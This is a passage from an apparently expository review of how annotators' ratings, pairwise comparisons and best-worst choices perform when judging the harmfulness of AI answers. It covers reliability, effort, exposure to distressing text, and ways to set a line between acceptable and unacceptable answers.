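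Other studies favour direct comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters agreed more when they compared captions for images directly than when the researchers inferred comparisons from their ratings, even though the inferred set left out every pair with equal ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that in the study of Chinese paintings, each expert's ranking was also closer to the consensus when the experts made comparisons (correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870). Wood and colleagues used crowd workers and short tweets, while the painting study used specialists who knew the works. Any of these differences could affect agreement, so a developer can't assume that comparisons will produce more of it on a new task.

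Wood and colleagues dropped best-worst choices after a pilot because annotators found them hard. In other teams' best-worst data, they found that annotators agreed very closely on the order of the best and worst items in a set, but agreement was "very poor" across all five pairs whose order an annotator's choices determine. The other four pairs each include an item that the annotator chose as neither best nor worst, and the differences there are smaller. Best-worst choices are therefore probably better for finding the extremes of a collection than for ordering the items in between.

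Simple labels can sometimes recover much of the same information as best-worst choices. In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), four trained linguists looked for bias in employees' praise of their co-workers, such as calling someone a great engineer "for a woman". They first labelled the kind of bias they saw in each sentence, if any, and then made best-worst choices among the 107 sentences that at least one of them had labelled as biased. The share of linguists who had seen bias in a sentence had a correlation of 0.72 with its best-worst score. Glenn and colleagues take this as a reason to use the simpler labels and keep every annotator's reply. The correlation still leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained, partly because four yes-or-no replies can produce only a few different shares.

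### The same person, asked again

Safety researchers rarely ask the same annotators the same question twice, but there is some recent evidence from comparisons of AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in which they had preferred one of the answers. They preferred the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called that answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

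Pairwise choices also change, even when people judge answers to their own questions. The 32 percent of choices that changed here should not be compared with the 37 percent of ratings that changed in the 2017 experiment, because one study concerned whole answers and the other short terms, and a rating counts as changed if it moves by a single point. With only 75 repeats, the difference between strong and weak preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers still acted on it by testing their models only on the strong preferences. This makes the test data cleaner but removes the close cases, which in a harm dataset would include many of the borderline answers.

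Inconsistent annotators can distort an average because their errors don't always cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied inconsistent replies in PluriHarms, the dataset with 100 harm ratings per prompt, and in PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators must therefore have differed from the others in a particular direction.

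Split-half reliability can't detect the shift that inconsistent annotators cause in average scores, because both random halves contain about the same share of them and shift by about the same amount. Removing these annotators isn't always right, since people with real but unsettled views may also be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving replies from such people less weight or interpreting them with caution, and excluding replies that reflect no opinion.

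### Whether the formats agree with each other

Two formats can each be reproducible and still produce different scores. In the 2017 experiment, the correlation between the ratings and the best-worst scores was 0.93 across all terms, and lower with fewer annotations. If both formats measured exactly the same thing, random error should have lowered the correlation only to about 0.98, according to the Spearman-Brown formula and the usual correction for unreliable measurements. For positive phrases with a negator, the correlation was −0.05, while random error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.5. Hollis and Westbury found correlations from 0.77 for arousal to 0.96 for valence. They suspect that the formats measure partly different things, because the formats' predictions did not seem to converge with more data.

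The main evidence on AI answers comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). Thirteen online workers rated individual answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The workers judged overall quality, of which harmlessness was only one part. The researchers pooled the replies of three workers in each format and checked whether the ratings implied the same preference as the comparisons. The table shows the percentage of 500 pairs with each combination of results.

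| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 better | Comparison: answer 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Answer 1 rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Answer 2 rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6 percent of the pairs. They produced opposite preferences for 14.2 percent, and for the other 45 percent, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The mismatch rate people usually quote, 59 percent, combines these last two groups, so it makes the formats look less related than they are. When both formats produced a preference, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. That is more than the half expected by chance, but it gives developers little reason to treat the formats as interchangeable.

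Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth worker's comparisons with the pooled view of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7 percent agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons was 63 percent. The two formats therefore matched each other about as well as one worker matched three others within a single format. Pooled views should be steadier than one person's, which suggests that changing the format added some disagreement. The study can't show how much, because no worker did both tasks.

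The mismatched pairs were also closer in quality than the matched ones. In a further test, the researchers compared ratings of two answers shown side by side with ratings of the same answers shown separately. The two sets of ratings did not match on 58 percent of 500 pairs. Seeing another answer may therefore affect people's judgements more than whether they reply with a number or a choice. But the researchers did not repeat the separate ratings, so the mismatches could also be ordinary inconsistency.

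The format people used to evaluate finished models also affected which training data appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the system trained on comparisons won 45.1 percent of the time, the one trained on ratings won 39.2 percent, and a randomly picked answer won 33.9 percent. When people rated the answers instead, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared, and both systems beat random picking by four to five points.

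### Close pairs and distant pairs

How well people agree on a comparison depends heavily on how far apart the items are. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for safety, using a dataset that sorts images, requests and AI answers into five levels of risk. Requests and answers are at the lowest level if three AI judges all label them safe, at the highest if all three label them unsafe, and in between if the judges disagree. Human annotators saw 1,500 pairs and picked the riskier item in each or declared a tie.

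| Distance between the items | Picked the higher-level item | Tie | Picked the lower-level item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

Annotators declared a tie for 67.6 percent of pairs at the same level, so in about a third of these pairs they saw a difference that the five levels don't record. With ties left out, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a severity gap of about 1.4 for items one level apart and 2.6 for items further apart, which is consistent with roughly evenly spaced levels. But the levels reflect how firmly AI judges agree that something is unsafe, and a crude insult can be more obviously unsafe than a subtle but dangerous set of instructions. The test therefore shows that people mostly agree with the order, but it is weaker evidence that the top level contains the worst harms.

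The choice of pairs can also change a study's results. If a test had four distant pairs for every close one, people would pick the expected item 76.5 percent of the time. With four close pairs for every distant one, the same people would pick it 65.5 percent of the time. Agreement figures from different studies therefore can't show which format is better unless the items are equally far apart. A developer who wants to compare formats has to use the same items for each.

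AI judges also have difficulty with close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), these judges compared essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Their verdicts changed with the order of the essays mostly when the two essays were close in score. Judges with more of these inconsistent verdicts also made more circular choices (correlation 0.928). Much of the circularity in AI judges' choices therefore seems to result from difficulty with close pairs. It need not come from a rule that weighs several kinds of harm, like the one that produced the cycle among X, Y and Z.

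### Reliable averages of divided groups

If 3,000 annotators rate the four invented answers, and a third of them judge like P, a third like Q and a third like R, any random half will contain about 500 of each type. Both halves will therefore produce almost the same average ratings, and the split-half reliability will be close to 1, even though a thousand of the annotators put A, B and C in the opposite order. The same happens with pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices, because both halves contain about the same mixture of people whichever format is used.

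High split-half reliability means that another sample from the same population would produce nearly the same scores. People in the sample may still disagree, and a different population might produce different scores. If a developer replaced half of the P and Q annotators with people who judge like R, the order of the averages would change, but the new scores could be just as reliable.

In Glenn and colleagues' study of workplace bias, the four linguists agreed poorly on their labels, with a kappa of 0.32, but their best-worst scores had a split-half reliability of 0.84. Averaging isn't the only reason for the gap, because the linguists answered different questions in the two tasks. The same four people also contributed to both halves, so the 0.84 mainly shows that this group would produce similar scores again, and four other linguists might not.

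Agreement measures fall when a group is divided. In the invented example, P and Q agree on all six pairs, but each agrees with R on only three, so the average agreement is 67 percent. Three annotators with no real differences of opinion could produce the same figure by choosing inconsistently on close pairs. Asking each person the same questions again helps to tell these cases apart.

| Agreement between annotators | Each annotator's consistency over time | Likely explanation |
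|---|---|---|
| High | High | People share a view of the items |
| Low | High | People differ steadily, in their views or in how they use the scale |
| Low | Low | The items are close or confusing, or people have no settled view |

Annotators can each be consistent over time and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. "Harmful" is similarly ambiguous. An annotator who takes it to mean offensive may keep disagreeing with one who takes it to mean dangerous, even if they have the same values. To find this out, a developer would have to ask them what they think the word means or rewrite the instructions.

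## How much effort each format takes

To judge harm, annotators read the answers, remember what to judge them against, make the comparison and, when giving a rating, turn the result into a point on a scale.

Rating a single item relies on memory. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of the word "good", which can't be rated lower than "okay" or higher than "great", so an annotator has to place it relative to words that are not on the screen. Someone rating harm similarly has to remember which answers they gave a 3 earlier, or how the guidelines define a 3. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees both answers and has no scale to remember, but has twice as much to read.

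A best-worst choice needs no scale either, but it involves more reading and comparing. With four answers, a methodical annotator can find the most and least harmful in four comparisons: A with B, C with D, the more harmful answers from those two pairs, and the less harmful ones. If the answers are long, the annotator has to keep all four in mind or reread them.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

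Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to compare pairs of items or to give each item a number. They turned the numbers into implied choices so they could count errors the same way for both groups.

| Task | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers | Errors, comparing | Errors, giving numbers |
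|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 98 s | 181 s | 6% | 17% |
| Ages in photographs | 31 s | 70 s | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 84 s | 144 s | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 316 s | 525 s | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 105 s | 185 s | 31% | 35% |

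Workers who compared items needed 27 to 56 percent less time and made fewer errors on every task except the taglines. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "errors" means disagreement between workers. The times cover whole tasks, so the comparison is fair only if both versions had the same number of questions. Estimating a distance in miles is also harder than picking one of five labelled points, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary ratings.

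Comparisons save less time when the items take longer to read. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, eight people took an average of 10.2 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image and 9.5 seconds to choose the better of two captioned images. The difference was not significant. Participants said they often had to reread a caption to decide where it belonged on the rating scale. According to the paper, comparing involves about twice as much reading, which uses up most of the time saved on the decision. If this is right, comparing two long answers will take more time than rating one.

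Results conflict even when the task involves no reading. The caption paper cites an experiment by Bethi and colleagues in which people took 27 seconds to rate a painting but 10 seconds to compare two. Zhao and colleagues' experts on Chinese painting spent about 8.5 seconds on each comparison and no more than about 7 on each rating, judging from the project's total hours. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested both formats on computer-generated gestures and found that people finished a page of comparisons about 6 seconds faster than a page of ratings (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 9.8 seconds).

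If a developer wants every pair compared, the total effort depends more on the number of questions than on the time each one takes. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) tested star ratings, pairwise comparisons and magnitude estimation, in which people make up their own numerical scale. Each star rating or comparison was quick, but comparing every pair took the longest overall. Magnitude estimation took the longest per question, and many participants complained that they had to remember all their earlier ratings.

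### Pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices

The most detailed evidence on pairwise comparisons and best-worst choices comes from health research. Himmler, Soekhai and colleagues (2021), in *What works better for preference elicitation among older people?*, randomly assigned 477 people aged 65 and over to different versions of a survey about quality of life. One group chose between two descriptions of a person's life, each covering nine aspects such as physical health and independence. Another group saw one description at a time and picked its best and worst aspects.

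The pairwise group took 6.0 minutes on average to answer 13 questions, and the best-worst group took 7.2. Nobody dropped out of the pairwise group, while 3.2 percent of the best-worst group did. The pairwise group also found the questions clearer and was more willing to answer extra ones. Both groups sped up as they went, so 13 questions were too few to show much fatigue, but annotators often answer hundreds.

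When the researchers repeated a question, 4.4 percent of the pairwise group changed their choice. In the best-worst group, 17.8 percent changed both picks and 61 percent changed at least one. Some of this difference is due to chance, since someone guessing would repeat a pairwise choice half the time but would repeat at least one of two picks from nine options only 22 percent of the time.

The pairwise questions also had the advantages of shorter text, two descriptions that were identical on five of the nine aspects, and shades of purple that marked better and worse conditions. The colours alone probably don't explain the result, because a third group took 7.6 minutes on best-worst questions with the same colours.

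Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, asked 24 university staff and students to say what they were thinking as they answered pairwise and best-worst questions about which health programmes to fund. Participants rated the difficulty of the pairwise questions 3.04 on average and the best-worst questions 3.54, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Three-quarters preferred the pairwise questions. When a question came up again, 22 of the 24 repeated their pairwise choice, but only 10 repeated both best-worst picks.

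Half the participants usually picked the most important feature of a programme first and then the least important. Nobody appeared to compare every possible pair of extremes, which the maximum-difference account supposes people do. Some had trouble with the word "least", because every feature seemed important or because one seemed completely irrelevant. Harm annotators could face the same problem when picking the "least harmful" of four dangerous answers, or of four polite refusals.

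In both health surveys, a best-worst question described one life or programme, and people chose among its features. A pairwise question described two lives or programmes. In harm annotation, people choose among whole answers, and a best-worst question contains four answers while a pairwise question contains two. Best-worst questions therefore take more reading, so their extra time could be larger than in the surveys. But picking from four answers may be easier than picking from seven or nine features.

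Some researchers choose the best-worst format because they expect it to be easier. *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* uses it because comparing two descriptions with eight parts each seemed too demanding. *Outcome preferences of older people with multiple chronic conditions and hypertension* uses it partly because some respondents had mild cognitive impairment. Both assumptions are reasonable for those surveys, but neither choice was based on a measured difference in effort.

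People often find best-worst tasks somewhat hard. In *Japanese preference weights of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit for Carers*, 62 percent of 914 respondents called the questions difficult, although most of these chose "slightly difficult". The median time was 8.5 minutes. The researchers had already excluded 201 people, most or all of them for finishing in under 4.5 minutes, so the median would have been lower with them included.

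*Two for the price of one* (2022) comes closer to harm annotation because its respondents chose among whole options. It randomly assigned them to pick the best and the worst, pick the best and the second best, or rank the options. For researchers who want more than one choice from each set, it recommends the other two formats over best-worst choices. A safety team that mainly cares about severe failures could similarly ask for the most and second most harmful answers.

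### A reading budget

Suppose every answer is 200 words long and annotators read each one once per question. A rating then requires 200 words of reading, a pairwise comparison 400 and a best-worst choice among four answers 800. The table shows what feedback each format yields for that amount of reading.

| Question | Words read | Implied pairs | Words per implied pair | Equivalent separate comparisons | Words per separate comparison |
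|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.00 | 400 |
| Set of three | 600 | 3 | 200 | 2.25 | 267 |
| Set of four | 800 | 5 | 160 | 2.78 | 288 |
| Set of five | 1,000 | 7 | 143 | 3.06 | 327 |

The number of words read per implied pair always falls as sets get larger, but this overstates the savings because the pairs from one reply are not independent evidence. For equally harmful answers, the earlier factor of 1.8 reduces the five pairs from a set of four to the equivalent of 5/1.8 = 2.78 separate comparisons. The last two columns apply this correction to each set size. After the correction, a set of four saves 28 percent of the reading that pairwise comparisons need, compared with 60 percent before it, and a set of three saves slightly more than a set of four.

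Ratings can be efficient too. A single rating doesn't order any pairs, but a person who rates four answers also reads 800 words, and their ratings can order all six pairs. In practice they will order fewer, because some answers will get the same rating. The annotator's standard may also shift from one answer to the next.

The table assumes that annotators choose as consistently among four answers as between two. Shah and colleagues write that choices become noisier as the number of options grows, and they cite advice to compare no more than seven, but they did not measure the increase in noise. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (Lombardo, Boiardi and colleagues, 2020) uses pairwise comparisons for online volunteers and workers partly because a best-worst vote is more complex, but it does not test this either.

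A set of four would lose its advantage over pairs if annotators became even slightly less consistent. When answers are close in severity, the information in a choice is proportional to the square of λ, the scale factor that measures how consistent the annotator is. The advantage would therefore disappear if λ fell by about 15 percent, which would turn a 73 percent majority into a 70 percent one.

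### From single words to long answers

Best-worst choices may take more effort than ratings for long answers, even though they took less for single words. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, using three times as many best-worst sets as terms gave scores as reliable as ten ratings per term. Each set contains four terms, so annotators read each term 12 times on average, compared with ten times for ratings. Reading a word takes almost no time, so answering fewer questions saved effort. With 200-word answers, the same design would require annotators to read 2,400 words per answer for best-worst choices and 2,000 for ratings.

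Best-worst choices could still be worth the extra reading if long answers are especially hard to place on a scale, as phrases with "might" were in that experiment. Researchers have also used the format for items longer than a phrase. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), annotators saw four pairs of sentences at a time and picked the most and least closely related pairs. Eight sentences per question is still much less to read than four full chatbot answers.

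Annotators who face 800 words may also skim. Himmler and colleagues found signs of a similar shortcut when they repeated a coloured best-worst question with the same text but reversed colours. Forty-seven percent of people changed both their best and worst picks, compared with about 20 percent when the colours stayed the same. Many had apparently relied on the colours, as annotators judging harm might rely on swear words.

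### Repeated exposure to harmful text

In safety work, reading can distress annotators as well as take up their time, because the text can be hateful, graphic or frightening. A format that needs fewer questions doesn't necessarily reduce this exposure. If annotators read each of 1,000 harmful answers eight times, they have 8,000 exposures in total, whether they complete 8,000 ratings, 4,000 comparisons or 2,000 best-worst choices from sets of four.

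The format affects how closely people have to read. Someone rating an answer can often stop at the first sentence that clearly deserves a 5, while someone choosing the worst of four severe answers has to study the details of each.

Adaptive designs can increase how often people see the worst material. Lombardo and colleagues designed a method for judging how closely words are related. It runs in rounds, and only the top-scoring items go on to the next round. After five rounds, the remaining items have appeared five times as often as those dropped after the first. The researchers suggest showing the top items about 100 times or more. If a developer used this method to find the most harmful answers, people would see the worst ones most often. The developer could limit this by capping the number of severe answers each person sees and by dropping answers once their severity is clear enough.

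People in the caption and quality-of-life studies were not reading abuse or instructions for violence, so their dropout rates are a poor guide to dropout in harm annotation. Dropout could also bias the scores. If the people most disturbed by a kind of content leave first, those who remain may rate it as less severe than the original group would have.

### What mixed designs assume about cost

Methods that combine ratings and comparisons have to account for how much money or time each takes. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) assign each format its own amount and, for most of the process, choose the question that most reduces a measure of expected selection error per unit of money or time. They treat these amounts as known and do not measure them. They cite White and colleagues for the view that ratings can be cheaper and easier than comparisons,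 whereas Shah and colleagues found comparisons faster. Both claims may be right, because Goldberger and Rudi's ratings are a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while Shah and colleagues' workers had to produce a number.

A fixed estimate of effort for each format also leaves out the length of the answers. Comparing two one-line refusals may take less time than rating a single page of chemistry. A developer who wants to mix formats can time annotators on a small sample of the actual answers, then estimate the effort for each question from its format and word count.

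## The line between acceptable and unacceptable

Besides cost, another reason to mix formats is that comparisons alone cannot establish whether an answer is acceptable, however many are collected. Suppose four mild answers have severities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four dangerous ones have severities of 10, 11, 12 and 13. The Bradley-Terry and maxdiff models use only the gaps between answers, which are the same in both groups, so they predict the same choices for each group. A developer who saw only the choices could not tell the mild group from the dangerous one.

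Comparing answers across the two groups would show that the second group's answers are worse, but not where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls, because all eight answers might be acceptable, or none of them.

*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) explains that comparisons lack the scale's origin, or zero point, and discusses what this means for differences between people. In harm data, comparisons might show that one group of annotators sees a wider gap between insults and bad medical advice than another group. They would not show whether the first group considers the advice more harmful or the insults less harmful than the second group does.

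A filter needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable because it has to block or pass each item. With only relative scores, a developer could block the worst tenth of requests, but that rule would block a tenth of the homework questions on a school website and pass nine-tenths of the requests on a forum for fraudsters. Release decisions also need this line. If annotators find a new model's answers less harmful than the old model's in 80 percent of comparisons, the new model is safer, but it may still be too dangerous to release. Developers also couldn't use those comparisons to check a rule such as "no more than one unacceptable answer in 1,000".

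### Clinicians' choices and ratings

For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected both comparisons and ratings from the same people. More than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries used an evaluation platform called MOOVE to judge 13 language models' answers to medical questions. They made 26,804 comparisons without knowing which models they were judging, and rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness. A −2 means a severe failure, such as dangerous advice, and a −1 means a notable problem that could mislead someone. The researchers counted both as failures.

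The table shows the three most preferred and the two least preferred of the 12 models whose results the paper lists.

| Model | Preference score (Bradley-Terry) | Harmlessness ratings of −1 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

Based on the scores, clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS's answer to Llama's about 79 percent of the time, yet GPT-OSS failed more than twice as often. High preference didn't reliably predict failure either, since the second and third most preferred models had low failure rates. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failures, but the figures it lists for the 12 models give about −0.06, or almost no relationship.

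Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. They also looked at 5,168 comparisons in which the clinician had rated both answers. The chosen answer scored lower on harmlessness than the rejected one in 4.0 percent of these comparisons, and no higher in 46.0 percent. They describe the 46.0 percent as having "no positive safety signal".

Most of that 46.0 percent consists of ties. The two answers had equal scores in 42.0 percent of votes, and the chosen answer had the higher score in 54.0 percent. When the scores differed, clinicians preferred the more harmless answer 93 percent of the time. If both answers are harmless, clinicians can't vote for a safer one, and a five-point scale will also hide small differences. The 93 percent may be too high, though, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings, and may have kept them consistent.

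The platform also asked clinicians which answer was better, not which was safer, so someone who chose the clearer of two harmless answers did what the question asked. The researchers predicted votes from differences between the answers, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. The paper concludes that surface features count for slightly more than safety. But all the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap a great deal. Leaving something out of a medical answer can also be unsafe.

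The gap between GPT-OSS and Llama is also uncertain because the models answered different questions, as the paper acknowledges. Harmlessness failures made up 1.4 percent of ratings in reproductive health and 31.2 percent in pathology. If pathology made up 56 percent of one model's cases and 18 percent of the other's, with reproductive health making up the rest, two equally safe models could have failure rates of 18.0 and 6.8 percent.

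A better study would give every model the same cases and ask which answer is safer. That would probably produce a ranking closer to the safety ratings, but still not a failure rate. The 18.0 percent failure rate could be calculated only because clinicians also used a scale on which −1 has a stated meaning.

The paper's remedy doesn't set a line between acceptable and unacceptable either. If a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reversed the vote and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. This changes some models' ranks, but the new scores are still relative.

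### Reference items

The simplest way to add a line to comparative data is to include an answer whose status is already known. A policy team could choose one that is only just acceptable under its rules and place it in many of the sets. Subtracting its severity score from every other answer's score puts the line at zero, so any answer with a positive score is unacceptable. If this reference answer takes one of the four places in every set, annotators need a third more sets to see each of the other answers as often as they would without it.

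This method applies the developer's line, so it doesn't measure where annotators would draw their own. If B is the reference in the invented example, P and Q both place A below the line and C and D above it. Their choices are the same as before, so the developer still can't see that P would block B and Q would allow it. R finds A worse than B and C milder than B, so for R the same reference puts A above the line and C below it. As with vignettes, the method works best if people agree about the reference.

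In *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, Orme (2009) tested how well different anchors work by deliberately creating the zero-point problem. Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which sells software for best-worst surveys. In the week before the 2008 US presidential election, 150 people who leaned Democratic made best-worst choices among 30 policies. The next day, new groups saw only the 15 most popular policies or only the 15 least popular. Orme then tried to put the two halves back on one scale.

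Ratings were a less fixed standard than one might expect, because people apparently adjusted the scale to the policies they saw. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave their favourite policy an average of 3.98 if they had seen the popular half and 3.99 if they had seen the unpopular half. However, the policies they eliminated first did get lower ratings in the unpopular half (2.30 against 3.16). Annotators who see only mild answers may similarly give the worst of them a 4.

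Orme compared three anchors by measuring how much of the variation in the original 30 scores the recombined scores explained. Scores from random halves of the first group explained 96 percent of each other's variation, so 96 percent was roughly the most an anchor could achieve.

| Anchor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five policies, with the line between 3 and 4 | 70% |
| The same, after people had named and rated their own best and worst policies | 83% |
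| Comparisons between the listed policies and the ones people had named | 91% |

The last method worked because the two groups' favourites from the list fared differently against ideas from outside it. People who had seen the unpopular half preferred their own best idea to their favourite from the list 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for people who had seen the popular half. In a second study, with about 600 Canadians, the same method explained 85 percent.

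The method assumes that everyone's extremes are about equally extreme, though Orme recognises this may not be true. If annotators had to name the worst answer they could imagine, one might think of a racial slur and another of instructions for a chemical weapon. Also, about 15 percent of people in the first study couldn't name four usable policies.

### All, some or none

Louviere, who invented best-worst choices, also proposed a way to let people set their own threshold, called anchored best-worst scaling. After each set, people say whether all, some or none of the items pass the threshold, which for harm could be "acceptable". Lattery (2010), in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, explains how to fit the replies into the usual model by adding an imaginary item exactly at the threshold. In harm data, "none" means that every answer in the set is more harmful than the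 imaginary item, and "all" means that every answer is less harmful. "Some" means that the most harmful answer is more harmful than the imaginary item and the least harmful one is less harmful, but the others could be on either side.

The choice of sets affects whether the developer can distinguish P, who accepts only A, from Q, who accepts A and B. If they see all four answers together, both say "some", and their replies are identical again. If they see every set of three, their replies still match for ABC, ABD and ACD. But for BCD, P says that none are acceptable and Q says that some are. Since Q also picks B as the least harmful of the three, the developer learns that B is acceptable to Q and unacceptable to P.

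"Some" is a common reply. It made up 72 percent of replies from the 163 people in Lattery's market research survey who saw four items at a time. An early version of the method ignored these replies, and its model correctly identified whether a person placed all, some or none of the items above the line for only 50 of the 163 people. Using the replies raised this to 162. Larger sets produce "some" more often and leave more items between the best and the worst, so Lattery recommends sets of four, or five at most.

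Lattery also tested a direct version, in which people tick every item that passes in a list at the end. This took about 19 seconds for 20 items, while the follow-up question took 4.3 seconds per set, or about a minute over 15 sets. The line fell in different places in the two versions. In 18 to 20 percent of the cases where both gave a clear result, people called an item "very important" in the follow-up questions but didn't tick it in the list. The opposite happened in only 4 to 5 percent. The line also moved when people saw 12 of the items instead of all 20, especially in the direct version. Lattery suspects that people who see a long list judge the items against each other.

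An anchor can work well if everyone is thinking of the same line. Orme (2018), in *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?*, had 350 online workers make best-worst choices about the populations of nine European countries, then asked whether some of the countries had more than 50 million people. The estimated line correctly fell between Italy (59 million) and Spain (46 million). But the workers had seen the true figures at the start, and everyone understands 50 million the same way, which isn't true of "acceptable".

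Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, tested a line that depends on personal judgement, namely whether a video game is worth buying. They had 448 people in Germany make best-worst choices among 16 PlayStation games, with either follow-up questions or a list. Both versions predicted later choices about equally well, but they again put the line in different places. When the best-worst choices could determine a real prize, buying nothing ranked first in attractiveness with the follow-up questions but fifth with the list. The follow-up questions were therefore stricter than the list here but more lenient in Lattery's survey, so a developer can't assume that either version is always stricter.

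People were also inconsistent about where they drew their own line. Each game appeared in four sets, and only 28 to 33 percent of those who answered the follow-up questions never contradicted themselves about whether a game was worth buying. Real stakes made the model less likely to predict a purchase when the person chose to buy nothing. This error occurred in 22 percent of cases when the best-worst choices were hypothetical and in 10 percent when they could lead to a prize. Harm annotators rarely face consequences for where they draw the line, so their answers may differ from what they would decide if they were responsible for the filter.

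### Fitting ratings and comparisons together

An all-some-none question is a coarse rating of a whole set. A developer can also collect ordinary ratings of single answers and fit them together with comparisons. In the simplest version, annotators say whether an answer is unacceptable, and

P(i unacceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_i − t))),

where t is the position of the line on the severity scale. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the line in place of the second answer. Adding 10 to every severity and to t still changes nothing, but the distance from each answer to the line is now identifiable.

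A few ratings can then place many answers relative to the line. If 73 percent of annotators call B unacceptable, B lies 1 above the line. If 73 percent also find C worse than B, C lies 2 above the line, and the model predicts that 88 percent would call C unacceptable, even if nobody has rated it. This assumes that people are equally consistent in both formats. If they aren't, each format needs its own scale factor.

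Fageot and colleagues built a general version of this model, called SCoRa, which also accepts ratings with many levels and comparisons that record how large the difference is. It estimates a single line for all annotators. The researchers tested it on simulated judgements of 100 items, so they knew the true scores. When both formats cost the same and the computer picked items at random, mixing them did not help, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

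Mixing ratings and comparisons helped when the researchers changed several conditions. Comparisons cost up to eight times as much as ratings, a few items had very high scores, and errors on those items counted far more than other errors. The computer also used the ratings to choose which items to compare, favouring those that seemed to score highest. In the most favourable case, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took up 10 or 90 percent of the budget.

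This resembles a search for the worst failures, where most answers are harmless and a few matter a great deal. Ratings filter out the harmless ones with little effort, and comparisons separate the rest. But the budget in that case was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than any safety team could collect. The comparison-only version also had no ratings to guide its choice of pairs, so part of the gain probably came from choosing better pairs rather than from combining the two methods.

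Goldberger and Rudi worked with much smaller budgets. Their algorithm looks for the best few items in a pool and updates its estimates of all the items after each reply. For most of the process it favours questions about items near the selection cutoff, and close to the end it switches to questions that could immediately change the selection.

In simulations with 10 to 160 items, the budget covered four ratings per item. Ratings were right 75 percent of the time and comparisons 85 percent, but a comparison used two or three times as much of the budget as a rating. The algorithm mostly asked for ratings in the first half and then moved to comparisons between the leading items. With ratings alone, the loss in quality from picking the wrong items was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with this mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each used twice as much of the budget as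 a rating. When each used three times as much, the loss grew by 57 to 167 percent for comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 percent for the mixture.

A much simpler plan, which spent the first half of the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons, also did fairly well. It performed worse than the full algorithm in 22 of 24 set-ups, but by at most 29 percent. A safety team could try this plan first, although neither paper tested its method on real people's judgements.

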